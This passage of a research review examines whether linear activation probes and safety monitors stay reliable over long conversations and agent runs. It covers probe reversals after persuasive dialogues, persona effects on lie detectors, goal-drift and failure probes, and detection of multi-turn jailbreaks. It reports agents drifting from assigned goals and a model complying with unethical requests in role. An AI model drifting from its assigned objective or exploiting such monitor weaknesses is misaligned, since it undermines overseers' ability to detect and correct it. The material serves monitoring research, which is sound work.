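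The first test used a three-turn prompt in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees and then answers two questions wrong, stating for instance that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun. A probe trained only on questions without preceding text separated true from false answers cleanly at the start. It did much worse after the announcement, and after the two wrong answers it ranked false answers above true ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

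The first probe may have tracked the answer the model was expected to give rather than factuality. Chat models learn to answer truthfully, so in ordinary prompts the expected answer is also the true one, and a probe could learn either property. To separate them, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set and kept the labels tied to the facts. A direction that tracked the expected answer would get these examples wrong. The researchers used this stricter probe on the longer conversations.

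### What reversed and what stayed put

The researchers replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had written the model's side. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. In both, the margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin on questions about the conversation's subject fell below zero. In the consciousness conversation, all the answers also moved somewhat towards the non-factual side.

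The model's own answers changed in much the same pattern. The table gives the percentage that Lampinen and colleagues scored as correct.

| Questions | No prior text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

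The probe's accuracy on consciousness questions fell from 86.4% to 36.4% after the consciousness conversation, and its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero. Its accuracy on general facts fell only four points in each case. The probe therefore reversed on the subjects where the model had started to give different answers, so random decay is an unlikely explanation. Anyone reading the answers would also have noticed the change.

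In one follow-up, the model's answers and the scores did diverge. The researchers added a final turn to the chakras conversation in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions recovered much of the way but stayed below zero. The margin on generic questions fell unexpectedly, even though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

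The reversal did not depend on who had written the text. The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where its replies required it. The text alone may therefore be enough to reverse a score when an agent takes over a context from another model, as in the inherited trading runs of Menon and colleagues. Fiction changed the margin far less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed it, and a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it more.

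Among the smaller versions of Gemma 3, the 12B model showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4B model showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether size was responsible or whether the smallest model made poorer use of its context. Qwen3 14B, from a different model family, also showed a reversal on opposite day, but they could not test it on the consciousness conversation because it answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly even with no prior text. If the effect grows with size, frontier agents could be more exposed to it than any model in the study, but three sizes from one family are weak evidence for such a trend.

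Lampinen and colleagues tested whether finding the direction a different way would avoid the problem. They used contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that classifies answers to yes/no questions consistently, without using labels. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly. After a conversation, the directions from these runs often did worse than chance even on generic questions, so the unsupervised method was less robust than logistic regression.

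### Steering in the wrong direction

Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. They fitted a new direction at the token before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer would be "yes". Adding this direction pushed Gemma towards "yes" when there was no prior text, but towards "no" after the chakras conversation.

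This reversal is the best evidence that the direction itself had changed its function. If the conversation had only moved the model's activations along a fixed yes/no scale, a push towards "yes" should still have made "yes" more likely. On the consciousness questions, though, steering pushed answers the same way before and after the conversation, so the reversal appeared in one case out of two. The steering direction also came from a different token than the factuality probe, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that the experiment does not test whether the factuality direction has any causal role.

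*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a 2025 study of Llama-3.1-8B, found that behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate in the context, changing little at first and then switching fairly quickly. Steering changed when the switch occurred. If a long-running agent's activations change in the same way, a probe that passes a check at step 50 could fail by step 80.

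### The assumption of stable features

Other interpretability tools also depend on directions keeping their meaning. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make this argument about sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of learned directions, or features, that people then try to name. For activations x₁ to x_T, a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions D and a list of feature strengths z_t for each token by minimising

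Σ [‖x_t − D·z_t‖² + λR(z_t)]

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activation. The second penalises the use of many features at once, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Because the penalty is a plain sum over tokens, minimising it is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Π exp(−λR(z_t))

A product of this kind treats the tokens as independent draws from one distribution, with the same expected number of active features at token 5 as at token 50,000 and no relation between neighbouring tokens.

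Real activations violated both assumptions. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activations of two pretrained models occupied at each position in ordinary text, and the number rose steadily. It stayed nearly constant in artificial data with stable statistics. Correlations between tokens also depended on position, and the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in an activation. Their alternative method splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new. An objective that persists for hundreds of steps would presumably show up mostly in the predictable part.

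The measurements show that activations late in a text have different statistics, but they don't show that any direction has changed meaning. A feature could keep its meaning while more and more other features became active alongside it. Lampinen and colleagues cite the study in support of their view, but the evidence for changed meaning comes from the reversals they report.

Probes fitted or checked turn by turn suggest that many directions change only modestly. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) trained a separate classifier for agreement at each turn of a conversation. Each turn's direction was most similar to those of the turns just before and after it, and the similarity between turns rose as the conversation went on. The direction therefore moves but seems to settle. The study then used a single direction fitted to all turns.

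*Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. On turns 2 to 10, the probes still separated models instructed to take opposite ends of each scale in all 32 combinations of model and concept, with no sign reversals, and 31 of the differences were statistically significant. The average separation shrank for two concepts, from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations for interest and from 2.5 to 1.9 for impulsivity. Ten turns is short for an agent trajectory, but the result is evidence against the idea that accumulating context routinely reverses directions.

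### Movement along the assistant axis

Lu and colleagues instead describe change over a conversation as movement along a direction whose meaning stays fixed. The model moves along this direction, which they call the assistant axis, away from its default character and towards others. To measure this movement, they had other language models play users in four settings: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each setting, and repeated this with three target models and three simulated users. Activations stayed in the assistant's normal range during coding and writing, but moved far towards the other end of the axis in the therapy and philosophy conversations.

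The user's latest message seemed to matter more than the history. Lu and colleagues found that an embedding of that message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous reply. In one example, a prompt made Qwen 3 32B play a broker of insider information, and its activations started far from the assistant end of the axis. Ordinary how-to questions gradually moved them back toward it. The model had complied with earlier unethical requests every time, but after this shift it refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

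For agents, this suggests that a probe's score late in a run may depend largely on the contents of the last tool result. But an agent's messages are related to the whole history of the run, so the regression cannot cleanly separate the effect of recent text from that of accumulated context.

Position on the axis is also a poor guide to which character has replaced the assistant. When Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, distance from the assistant end correlated with harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles lay at similar distances, even though the demon complied with harmful requests more often. A monitor on this axis could detect that the model had taken on another character without showing what that character was trying to do.

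### Is a reversed score a mistake?

Lampinen and colleagues lean towards a role-play interpretation, in which the model's activations fit the part it is playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same. They replayed a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one insisting that they were conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the factuality scores swung back and forth with each change of speaker. A lasting change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with every message. The weak effect of stories also fits this interpretation, since a model writing a story about the Sun is not playing someone who believes the story.

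On this reading, the probe still works and measures what is true for the current character. That makes it a bad lie detector but might suit a goal probe, because someone monitoring an agent wants to know if it has taken on a role with a different objective. Preference probes whose scores follow an assigned persona show the same behaviour. The steady scores on generic questions also support this reading, since a direction that had reversed its meaning should have misclassified those as well.

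However, role-play does not always change truth scores. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave Llama 3.3 70B fifteen historical personas, including Darwin, and scored statements that are false today but that the character would have believed. On their scale, the average false statement scored 0 and the average true statement scored 1. Prompts and in-context examples changed the model's answers but had little effect on the scores. Even training on 300 answers in character raised the scores by only 0.05, and the model maintained such claims only 14% of the time when challenged.

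Other kinds of training had larger effects. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly, raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that a model can play a character while still representing the character's beliefs as false. They read the activation at the end of a statement in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read it at the model's answer. However, placing the statements in the model's own turn made no significant difference. Sturgeon and colleagues used prompts that described a character, whereas the chakras conversation showed the model arguing for specific claims over several turns, which may be why its effect was stronger.

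A flawed training set can also produce a reversal. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. It placed the true and the false answer to each question after the same persona prompt, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. On Gemma 3 27B, the AUROC of a probe trained by contrasting honest with untruthful instructions fell from 0.982 to 0.201.

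These reversals occur within a single turn, with no accumulated context. Von Klinski and colleagues traced part of the problem to whether an answer follows instructions. In one test, the instruction was to use square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and a wrong answer was in square ones. Eight of the nine earlier probes they tried on Llama ranked the wrong answers higher, which suggests that the probes had partly learned to detect compliance.

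The remedy resembled the opposite-day control. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts plus questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. When both answers were given under the same persona prompt, the probe scored 0.976 on Llama and 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, the same Gemma model that Lampinen and colleagues studied. Lampinen's probe was also trained on examples with instructions to answer wrongly, yet it still reversed after a conversation. The difference could come from the longer context, the rest of the training set, or the choice of token, since von Klinski and colleagues applied their probe to the marker that ends the model's turn. Running their probe on the chakras conversation would be an easy way to narrow down the cause.

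If roles cause much of the trouble, a probe could measure the role explicitly. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had small Llama models answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which these averages varied most. Probes that used only positions along those directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes trained on the full activations, though some did worse on data like their own training set. Neither the datasets nor the personas came from long agent runs.

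### From truth to goals

None of these experiments probed an objective, and an agent's current objective, unlike the truth of a factual claim, has no external standard to check a probe against. The experimenters always knew which answer should score higher, because sound cannot travel through a vacuum whatever role the model is playing. If an agent is told to cut emissions and its profit score rises over sixty steps, the agent may have adopted profit as a goal, or the direction may have come to track something else, such as the policy that recent news articles praise.

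A builder might try to rule out the second possibility by adding some of the probe's original training prompts at step 60 and checking that the probe still separates them. Lampinen's results suggest that this check could pass when it should fail, since the scores for generic questions kept their order while those for questions about the conversation's subject reversed. The test prompts would have to be about profit and emissions in that portfolio, with labels based on what the agent goes on to do. A sharper test could use models that inherit a drifting run. If the profit score rises just as much in a model that goes back to cutting emissions as in one that keeps buying oil stocks, the probe is responding to the inherited text.

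Tests of this kind would need to record actions, whereas Lampinen and colleagues measured only answers to questions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) counts a shift in belief as a change either in what the model says, from p(y | x) to p(y | x, c) once context c has accumulated, or in which tool calls it makes, from p(a | x) to p(a | x, c). The paper includes context that a model gathers through reading and research, without anyone trying to persuade it, which is how most of an agent's context builds up.

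They also acknowledge that they tested few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions. The main reversals come from two dramatic dialogues, a live repeat of one of them, and a scripted argument. These cases refute the claim that a linear direction always keeps its meaning, but they cannot show how often a goal probe would reverse in routine work.

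## The case for training probes on agent trajectories

If a probe fails late in a run because its training data contains nothing like late activations, the natural remedy is to train it on agent runs. The training data then includes the changes that occur over a long run, whether in the average activation, the subject of the text or the direction that represents the objective. Fitting the probe then requires finding weights that work despite these changes.

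An invented example shows how training on trajectories can prevent a reversal. Suppose activations have two entries, and a model pursuing profit produces (2, 1) early in a run and (−2, 1) late in it. A model pursuing low emissions produces (−2, −1) early and (2, −1) late. Both entries separate the goals early on, so early activations don't reveal that only the second is reliable later. A difference of means on those activations gives w = (4, 2), which scores late profit at −6 and late emissions at 6, reversing the two goals. Training on early and late activations together averages out the first entry and gives w = (0, 2), which scores profit at 2 and emissions at −2 throughout the run.

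If both entries change sign, no single direction works, and the builder needs different probes for different parts of the run. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) fits a separate linear probe for each layer and time step. Its agents work in two text simulations, ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores). This method needs many long runs, because a probe for step 300 can learn only from runs that reach step 300.

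### Predicting failure in ALFWorld

*Goal-Drift Probes*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, trains linear probes on runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld. One kind of probe identifies the agent's task with a balanced accuracy (the average of the per-task accuracies) of 83.4%. Another predicts three steps in advance that a run will fail, with an AUROC of 0.989, far above baselines that used the agent's behaviour, random projections or shuffled labels. The table gives the results of further tests of failure prediction.

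| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original runs | 0.989 |
| Step number removed from the activations | at least 0.939 at every layer |
| Task types left out of training | 0.99 on average |
| Two collections with new random seeds | 0.88–0.91 |
| A separate ALFWorld split, about 970 runs | 0.88–0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.97–0.98 |

Oddly, leaving out a whole type of task did not lower the score, but the score fell by about 0.1 on newly collected runs. Part of the original score may come from something peculiar to the first collection. The lower scores better indicate how such a probe would perform in use, and they are still good.

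Despite its title, *Goal-Drift Probes* uses failure as the label, and an agent may fail at a chore that it is still trying to do. A trading agent may also abandon low emissions for profit and still trade competently to the end. The paper found that the directions for different kinds of failure had cosine similarities of at least 0.79, and concluded that there is a single "about-to-fail" axis. That makes a failure alarm simpler, but a high score on such an axis doesn't distinguish an agent with a new objective from one that is merely stuck. The task-identity probe is closer to a goal probe, but its label is the assigned task, so it could succeed by detecting the instruction, as the read-outs in the robot study did.

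### Removing the step number

Failed runs are often longer than successful ones, because an agent that finishes its task stops, while one that doesn't continues to the step limit. Suppose the limit is 30 steps and every successful run ends by step 15. Every activation from step 16 onwards then comes from a failing run, so a probe that has learned only to count steps will predict failure perfectly from that point. Step counts are easy to learn from activations. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that the activations of coding agents could account for up to 98% of the variance in trajectory length.

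*Goal-Drift Probes* tests for this with step-index residualization. For each entry of the activation, the builder fits a straight line against the step number t and keeps only what the line leaves over:

r_t = x_t − α − βt

The vectors α and β hold the intercept and slope for every entry. Across the data used for the fit, no entry of r_t, and no weighted sum of entries, correlates with t. Probes on these remainders reach an AUROC of at least 0.939, so a straight-line effect of the step number cannot explain most of the result.

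Subtracting a best-fitting line could still leave a curved effect of step number. For example, an entry might equal 0 at steps 1 to 4 and 1 at step 5. The best-fitting line starts at −0.2 and rises by 0.2 a step, so subtracting it leaves 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.4 and 0.4. These remainders have zero correlation with the step number, but only the one at step 5 exceeds 0.3. If only failing runs reach step 5, a threshold of 0.3 is enough to predict failure. An activation with thousands of entries may contain many such curves, and a linear probe can combine them.

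For goal probes, residualization can also remove too much. If every run drifts by 0.05 per step along w, the fitted lines absorb all of that drift, and the residuals retain only differences between runs. It is safer to leave the activations unchanged and compare runs at the same step.

The choice of where in a run to test a predictor can also leak the run's length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt an earlier failure predictor that uses the agent's actions, and tested it a quarter of the way through each run. It scored 0.630 there, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of text. The final run length alone scored 0.614. The quarter point reveals the length because nobody can locate it until the run is over. Similarly, an observer can identify the point three steps before a failure only in hindsight, whereas a live monitor has to score every step as it happens.

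### Hard tasks and failing runs

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, compared runs at the same step. They trained a separate logistic regression for each of the first six rounds of a run and scored only the runs still going, so the round number could not help the probes. Their main experiments used a crafting game called TextCraft and a simulated online shop called WebShop, with three small models. In TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. In WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.591 and reached 0.896 by round 3. Simple behavioural measures, such as the number of error messages, were barely better than chance in the first round.

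Ruan and colleagues also tried ALFWorld with Qwen-2.5-7B, nearly the same set-up as in *Goal-Drift Probes*, and got 0.815, compared with 0.989 in that study. The step number may explain part of the gap, and so may timing, because Ruan and colleagues predicted from early rounds.

Comparing runs at one step still leaves a second shortcut, which is that some tasks are harder than others. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate it with two coding tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one of them nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty runs. Within either task it has an AUROC of 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same score. In general,

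A_overall = q·A_within + (1 − q)·A_between

where q is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs come from the same model and task. In the collections they studied, q never exceeded 0.0007, so overall AUROC revealed almost nothing about whether a predictor could tell a good run from a bad run of the same task. The data of Ruan and colleagues have the same structure. With 100 TextCraft tasks and eight runs of each, at most one pair in a hundred compares two runs of one task. They did keep the tasks used for training out of the test set, but a probe can recognise a hard task without having met it before.

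Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fitted linear probes to two open models to see what signal remains when task difficulty is held constant. Each model attempted 500 coding tasks ten times, and the probes used activations from after one, three, five and ten turns. Within tasks, the average AUROC was 0.513 for the first model and 0.509 for the second. For the first model, a baseline that used only the token position, its logarithm and the turn count beat the best activation probe by 0.03 to 0.09 in overall AUROC, but it was also at chance within tasks. The data rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55 for that model, but not a weaker signal.

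This is strong evidence against early failure prediction, but it is less informative about the late steps that matter for goal drift. In another collection of coding runs, the within-task AUROC of predictors based on the run's text rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, measured on the same set of runs. Failures were also easier to predict in weaker agents. Across 17 models, capability correlated with within-task AUROC at −0.66, and the predictors did no better than chance for the two strongest models. If the same holds for activations, such probes will be hardest to build for the most capable agents.

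Goal probes could learn the same shortcut. A probe trained on trading runs might learn that agents with angry stakeholders tend to drift, and then flag every such agent from the first email onwards. Ruling this out requires a test set that compares repeated runs of one task at the same step, including some runs that drift and some that don't. The trading simulation by Arike and colleagues has 20 runs per setting, so it could supply this comparison for any setting where only some of the runs drifted.

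### Measuring movement from turn to turn

Training on whole conversations also lets a probe use the path that activations take. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, applied this to users who lead a model towards a harmful request over several turns, each of which may look innocent. The method saves the activation v_t at the last token of each user turn and computes five numbers:

- the distance moved since the previous turn, ‖v_t − v_(t−1)‖
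- the cosine similarity of v_t and v_(t−1)
- the total distance moved so far
- the change in distance from one move to the next
- the average distance per move

Kulkarni gave these five numbers and v_t to a classifier. The classifier adds up the outputs of 300 small decision trees, so it is not a linear probe. On synthetic conversations with Gemma 3 27B, the five numbers raised detection from 76.2% to 93.8%, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. With the five numbers alone, the classifier still detected 89.6%.

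On real chatbot conversations, the classifier trained on synthetic ones had a false-positive rate of 99.1%. Kulkarni then trained on a mixture of synthetic conversations, real ones and a third set made up entirely of attacks. On new conversations from the same three sources, false positives fell to between 2% and 4% across four models, while detection was 85% to 89%. Without the real conversations in the mixture, the classifier flagged every harmless real conversation, and without the third set it detected none of that set's attacks. Training on the right kind of data therefore works very well, but here it did not help with kinds of data that were missing from the mixture.

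Kulkarni at first included the turn number as a sixth feature, but removing it improved detection by 1.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that attacks began about 81% of the way through the synthetic conversations but 26% of the way through the real ones, so a rule that treats late turns as suspicious would not transfer. The total distance moved still depends on length, however. A harmless conversation that moves 2 units at a time has covered 38 units by turn 20, more than the 35 units that an attack moving 5 at a time has covered by turn 8. Detection was 31% to 42% in real conversations of more than 20 turns and 53% to 58% in those of up to 10 turns. Kulkarni suspects that ordinary movement builds up and hides the attack. Kulkarni cut the conversations at 4,096 tokens, and an agent's run may be many times longer.

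Distance also doesn't measure direction, so an agent that switches from reading the news to placing trades would probably show a large distance even if its objective stayed the same.

### Agents that shorten their own context

Many long-running agents replace older steps with a summary when the context grows too long, and some later retrieve what they need from storage. An activation at step 300 then depends on what the memory system kept. The context may also be shorter at step 300 than it was at step 100, so correcting for the step number would not correct for context length.

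Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, tested whether activations show when an agent should compress its history or needs to recall earlier evidence that is no longer in its context. They used a language model to label these needs at 72,912 decision points from 2,521 long runs. Linear probes on Qwen3.5-9B's activations at the last token before each action reached an AUROC of 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall, compared with 0.751 and 0.552 for a baseline that used only context length and turn count. The improvement is large for recall, but it is modest for compression because scores varied by 0.04 to 0.07 between splits of the data.

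They then removed most of the history and trained new probes on what remained. The full-context scores in the table come from a small neural network, which did about as well as the linear probe. A block is one message from the agent with the tool results that follow it.

| Context kept | Share of tokens | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0.829 | 0.780 |
| Instructions only | 8.8% | 0.604 | 0.717 |
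| Instructions and the last two blocks | 26% | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| The same plus five older blocks chosen by word overlap | 66% | 0.832 | 0.769 |

Keeping a quarter of the text preserved most of the signal. The signal for the need to compress weakened more, perhaps because the evidence for it, such as repeated searches, is in the old steps. Evidence of goal drift may also be lost. After a summary, the instructions still state the assigned objective, but the sixty trades that show the agent departing from it may be gone.

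Since every row has its own probes, the table shows that the information survives, and leaves open whether a probe trained on full histories would still work on shortened ones. Wang, Yao and colleagues do derive a limit for that case. If shortening the context moves the activation from x to x′, the score of a fixed probe changes by at most

|w·x − w·x′| ≤ ‖w‖·‖x − x′‖

If ‖w‖ = 0.5 and an activation moves by 4 units, the probe's score can change by up to 2. A score that was 3 above the alarm threshold will stay above it, but one that was 1 above may fall below. A builder could measure how far activations move before relying on an old probe.

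There is evidence that the change affects the model. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted an agent's past reasoning from its context and measured how a frozen Qwen3.5-9B's next-token prediction changed. They then copied the last token's activation from the full-history version into the shortened one. This undid only 5% of the change in the prediction at layer 4, but 46% at layer 20 and 72% at layer 28. A large effect is expected near the output, where that one vector largely determines the next token. The layer 20 result is more informative because it shows that the deletion had altered an activation in the middle of the network, where many probes read.

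After its reasoning was deleted, the agent later reworked or replanned something 67.3% of the time if the conclusions existed nowhere else, compared with 36.2% if they were already in code, files or tool results. In the version of the trading simulation where the goal changes, the agent's realisation that the fund has passed $5 billion might exist only in its reasoning. If a summary omits it, the agent could go back to pursuing profit. Complete histories would contain no examples of this, so the probe's training runs should come from agents with the same memory system as the one it will monitor.

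The activations should also come from the model doing the work. Wang, Yao and colleagues built a memory controller in which Qwen3.5-9B reads the context while a different model does the work. This can suit memory needs, which are largely visible in the text. But if the working model has an objective it has not expressed in words or actions, a second model's activations would not reflect it.

### Labelling late steps

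All of these methods need labels, and labels for goals in long runs are hard to get. Drift has become rare in newer models, and a probe trained on the inherited runs of Menon and colleagues may learn to recognise the inherited text. Successful runs can be scarce too. The system built by Ruan and colleagues needs successful runs to set safe limits, and it stopped hardly any runs when they tried the weaker Qwen3-1.7B in ALFWorld, because that model seldom succeeded. Long contexts also take far more compute to process than short prompts.

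People also disagree about what to label. Arike and colleagues scored what the agent bought and what it failed to sell. They also asked it to state its goal at the end of each run, and had a language model judge whether the answer matched the assigned goal, the rival goal or a mixture. An agent that buys low-emission stocks, keeps its old oil shares and describes its goal correctly counts as drifting only on the measure of what it failed to sell. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead defines drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal, and gives the example of an agent that keeps searching for information it already has. Drift in this sense is close to inefficiency, and a failure probe would be a reasonable way to detect it.

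Giving a whole run one label takes little work but can harm training, because it marks the good steps before the drift as bad. Kulkarni compared labelling whole conversations with labelling each turn, using synthetic conversations. False-positive rates were 50% to 59% with one label per conversation, and 0.5% to 2% with a label for each turn, including a separate label for turns leading up to an attack. Those turns were also the hardest to label. When three language models relabelled a sample, they agreed with the original labels only moderately well (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was about 0.67), and agreement was lowest on the turns leading up to an attack. In a drifting agent, the steps just before the change would be the most useful to label and the hardest to agree on.

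Running the model again from different points gives a more objective label. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) did this for long mathematical reasoning by two Qwen3 models in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. From many points in each failed attempt, they sampled 8 or 16 continuations and measured the share that reached the right answer. They defined the step that ruined the attempt as the first one after which this share stayed at or below 10%. One could similarly define the onset of goal drift as the step after which few continuations return to the assigned goal. But sampling eight continuations at the start of a 60-step run, after step 1 and after every even step would take 256 partial runs.

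Even with these labels, late steps were not easy to find. For the smaller model, Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to identify the step that ruined an attempt. In ten runs, it never beat a rule that picked a late step based on the attempt's length. For the larger model, they used two probes that read the same activations to compare attempts ruined by one step with attempts that could still have been saved. One probe rated the ruined attempts as more likely to be correct 76% of the time, and the other 40% of the time. The probes differed in their labels and several other training details, any of which may have caused the disagreement.

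### Moving to another environment

A probe trained on agent runs also faces a transfer problem when the agent gets new tools or a new kind of task. Ruan and colleagues calibrated their ALFWorld probes on ALFWorld data and did not test probes from one environment in another. They advise updating the probe and thresholds with new labelled runs whenever conditions change, and say the choice of layer may also need rechecking. A new model needs new probes as well. Kulkarni trained classifiers on the five movement features from one model and applied them to another, where the classifiers did little better than chance on average.

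Short prompts are at least easy to vary, whereas a set of long runs usually covers few environments. A probe trained on late activations from a single trading simulation may also pick up features specific to that simulation, such as stock prices. The two environments of Menon and colleagues would allow a first test, in which a probe is trained on drift in the trading simulation and then used to detect drift in the emergency room.

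## How token position changes the size and mean of activations

A probe can fail late in a run even if its direction w still means the same thing, because late activations may be longer than early ones or have a different average. The length of an activation, or its norm ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Norms are well known to grow from one layer to the next and, in many models, to spike at the first token. It is much less clear whether they also grow with position after the first token. The few available measurements mostly show little growth, but they come from short texts.

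### Growth from layer to layer

Norms grow with depth because every layer adds its output to the residual stream and nothing rescales the total, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out. How fast they grow depends on the angles between these outputs. Sixteen outputs of length 3 add up to a vector of length 48 if they all point the same way, but 12 if they are all at right angles.

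This growth does not harm a probe that reads the same layer in training and in use. A late token passes through exactly as many layers as an early one, and it starts from its own entry in the embedding table rather than from a running total of the tokens before it. Attention brings in earlier context as an average with weights that sum to one, so a longer context does not by itself produce a larger sum.

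Recurrent models carry a state from each token to the next. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) found that the norm of this state increased over time in the smallest version of Mamba-2, a recurrent model. This state differs from a transformer's residual stream, so the result is not evidence about the probes discussed here.

### The spike at the first token

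Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured the norm of the first token's activation in two models over eight prompts. In the middle layers, this norm was about 593 in Llama-3.2-3B and 265 in Mistral-7B, roughly 14 times that of a typical later token at the same layer. The values were identical across prompts because both models start every text with the same marker, which has no earlier tokens to attend to. The marker's activation therefore cannot contain any information about an agent's objective.

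The size of the spike varies widely between models. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared the first token's norm with that of other tokens in sixteen models. The table gives each model's largest ratio across layers.

| Models | Largest ratio |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 |
| Pythia, five sizes | 10–42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11 |
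| Qwen3.5, five sizes | 3.4–5.7 |
| OLMo-2, three sizes | 1.5–2.7 |

The two ratios for Mistral-7B, 14 and 203, differ because the larger one comes from layer 2, where ordinary tokens still have small norms. If the first token already has a norm of 265 there, other tokens average about 1.3, compared with about 19 where the ratio is 14. Anyone building a probe therefore needs to measure the spike at the layer the probe reads.

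Researchers first noticed these tokens because of the attention they receive. In each attention head, the weights over earlier tokens must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Much of it goes to the first token, whatever that token is. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks and showed that a model keeps working well after its older context is removed if the sinks stay in memory.

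In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations, which are single entries of an activation vector whose absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. They found a handful of these at fixed places in the vector, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation, and the values hardly changed from one text to another.

### How the spikes form

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these entries through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the feedforward network in layer 2 of 32 creates the spike and the one in layer 31 removes it. In Qwen3 8B, the spike starts in layer 7 of 36. People who build probes most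 often use the layers in between, where the extreme values persist.

The feedforward network can produce such large values because for certain entries it behaves almost like a squaring function. If h is the token's normalized input, the output at one of these entries is approximately

output ≈ λ(s·h)²

where s is a fixed direction and λ is very large. A token whose overlap with s is 20 gets an output 400 times that of a token whose overlap is 1. The affected entries all have nearly the same s, so they spike together and in fixed proportions.

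Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the spike appears abruptly at one layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B). The normalization before the feedforward network also contributes by amplifying the first token more than the others. Attention sinks appear in the next layer.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how the spike leads to the sink. Before each block, the model rescales the activation to a standard length, usually with the formula

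RMSNorm(x) = √d · x/‖x‖

where d is the number of entries. Learned weights on the individual entries follow. Take two invented activations, (900, −400, 2, 1) and (900, −400, −1, 3). Dividing each by its norm gives about (0.914, −0.406, 0.002, 0.001) and (0.914, −0.406, −0.001, 0.003). The large entries have squeezed out the differences, so attention heads receive nearly the same vector every time and can use it as a fixed place to put spare weight.

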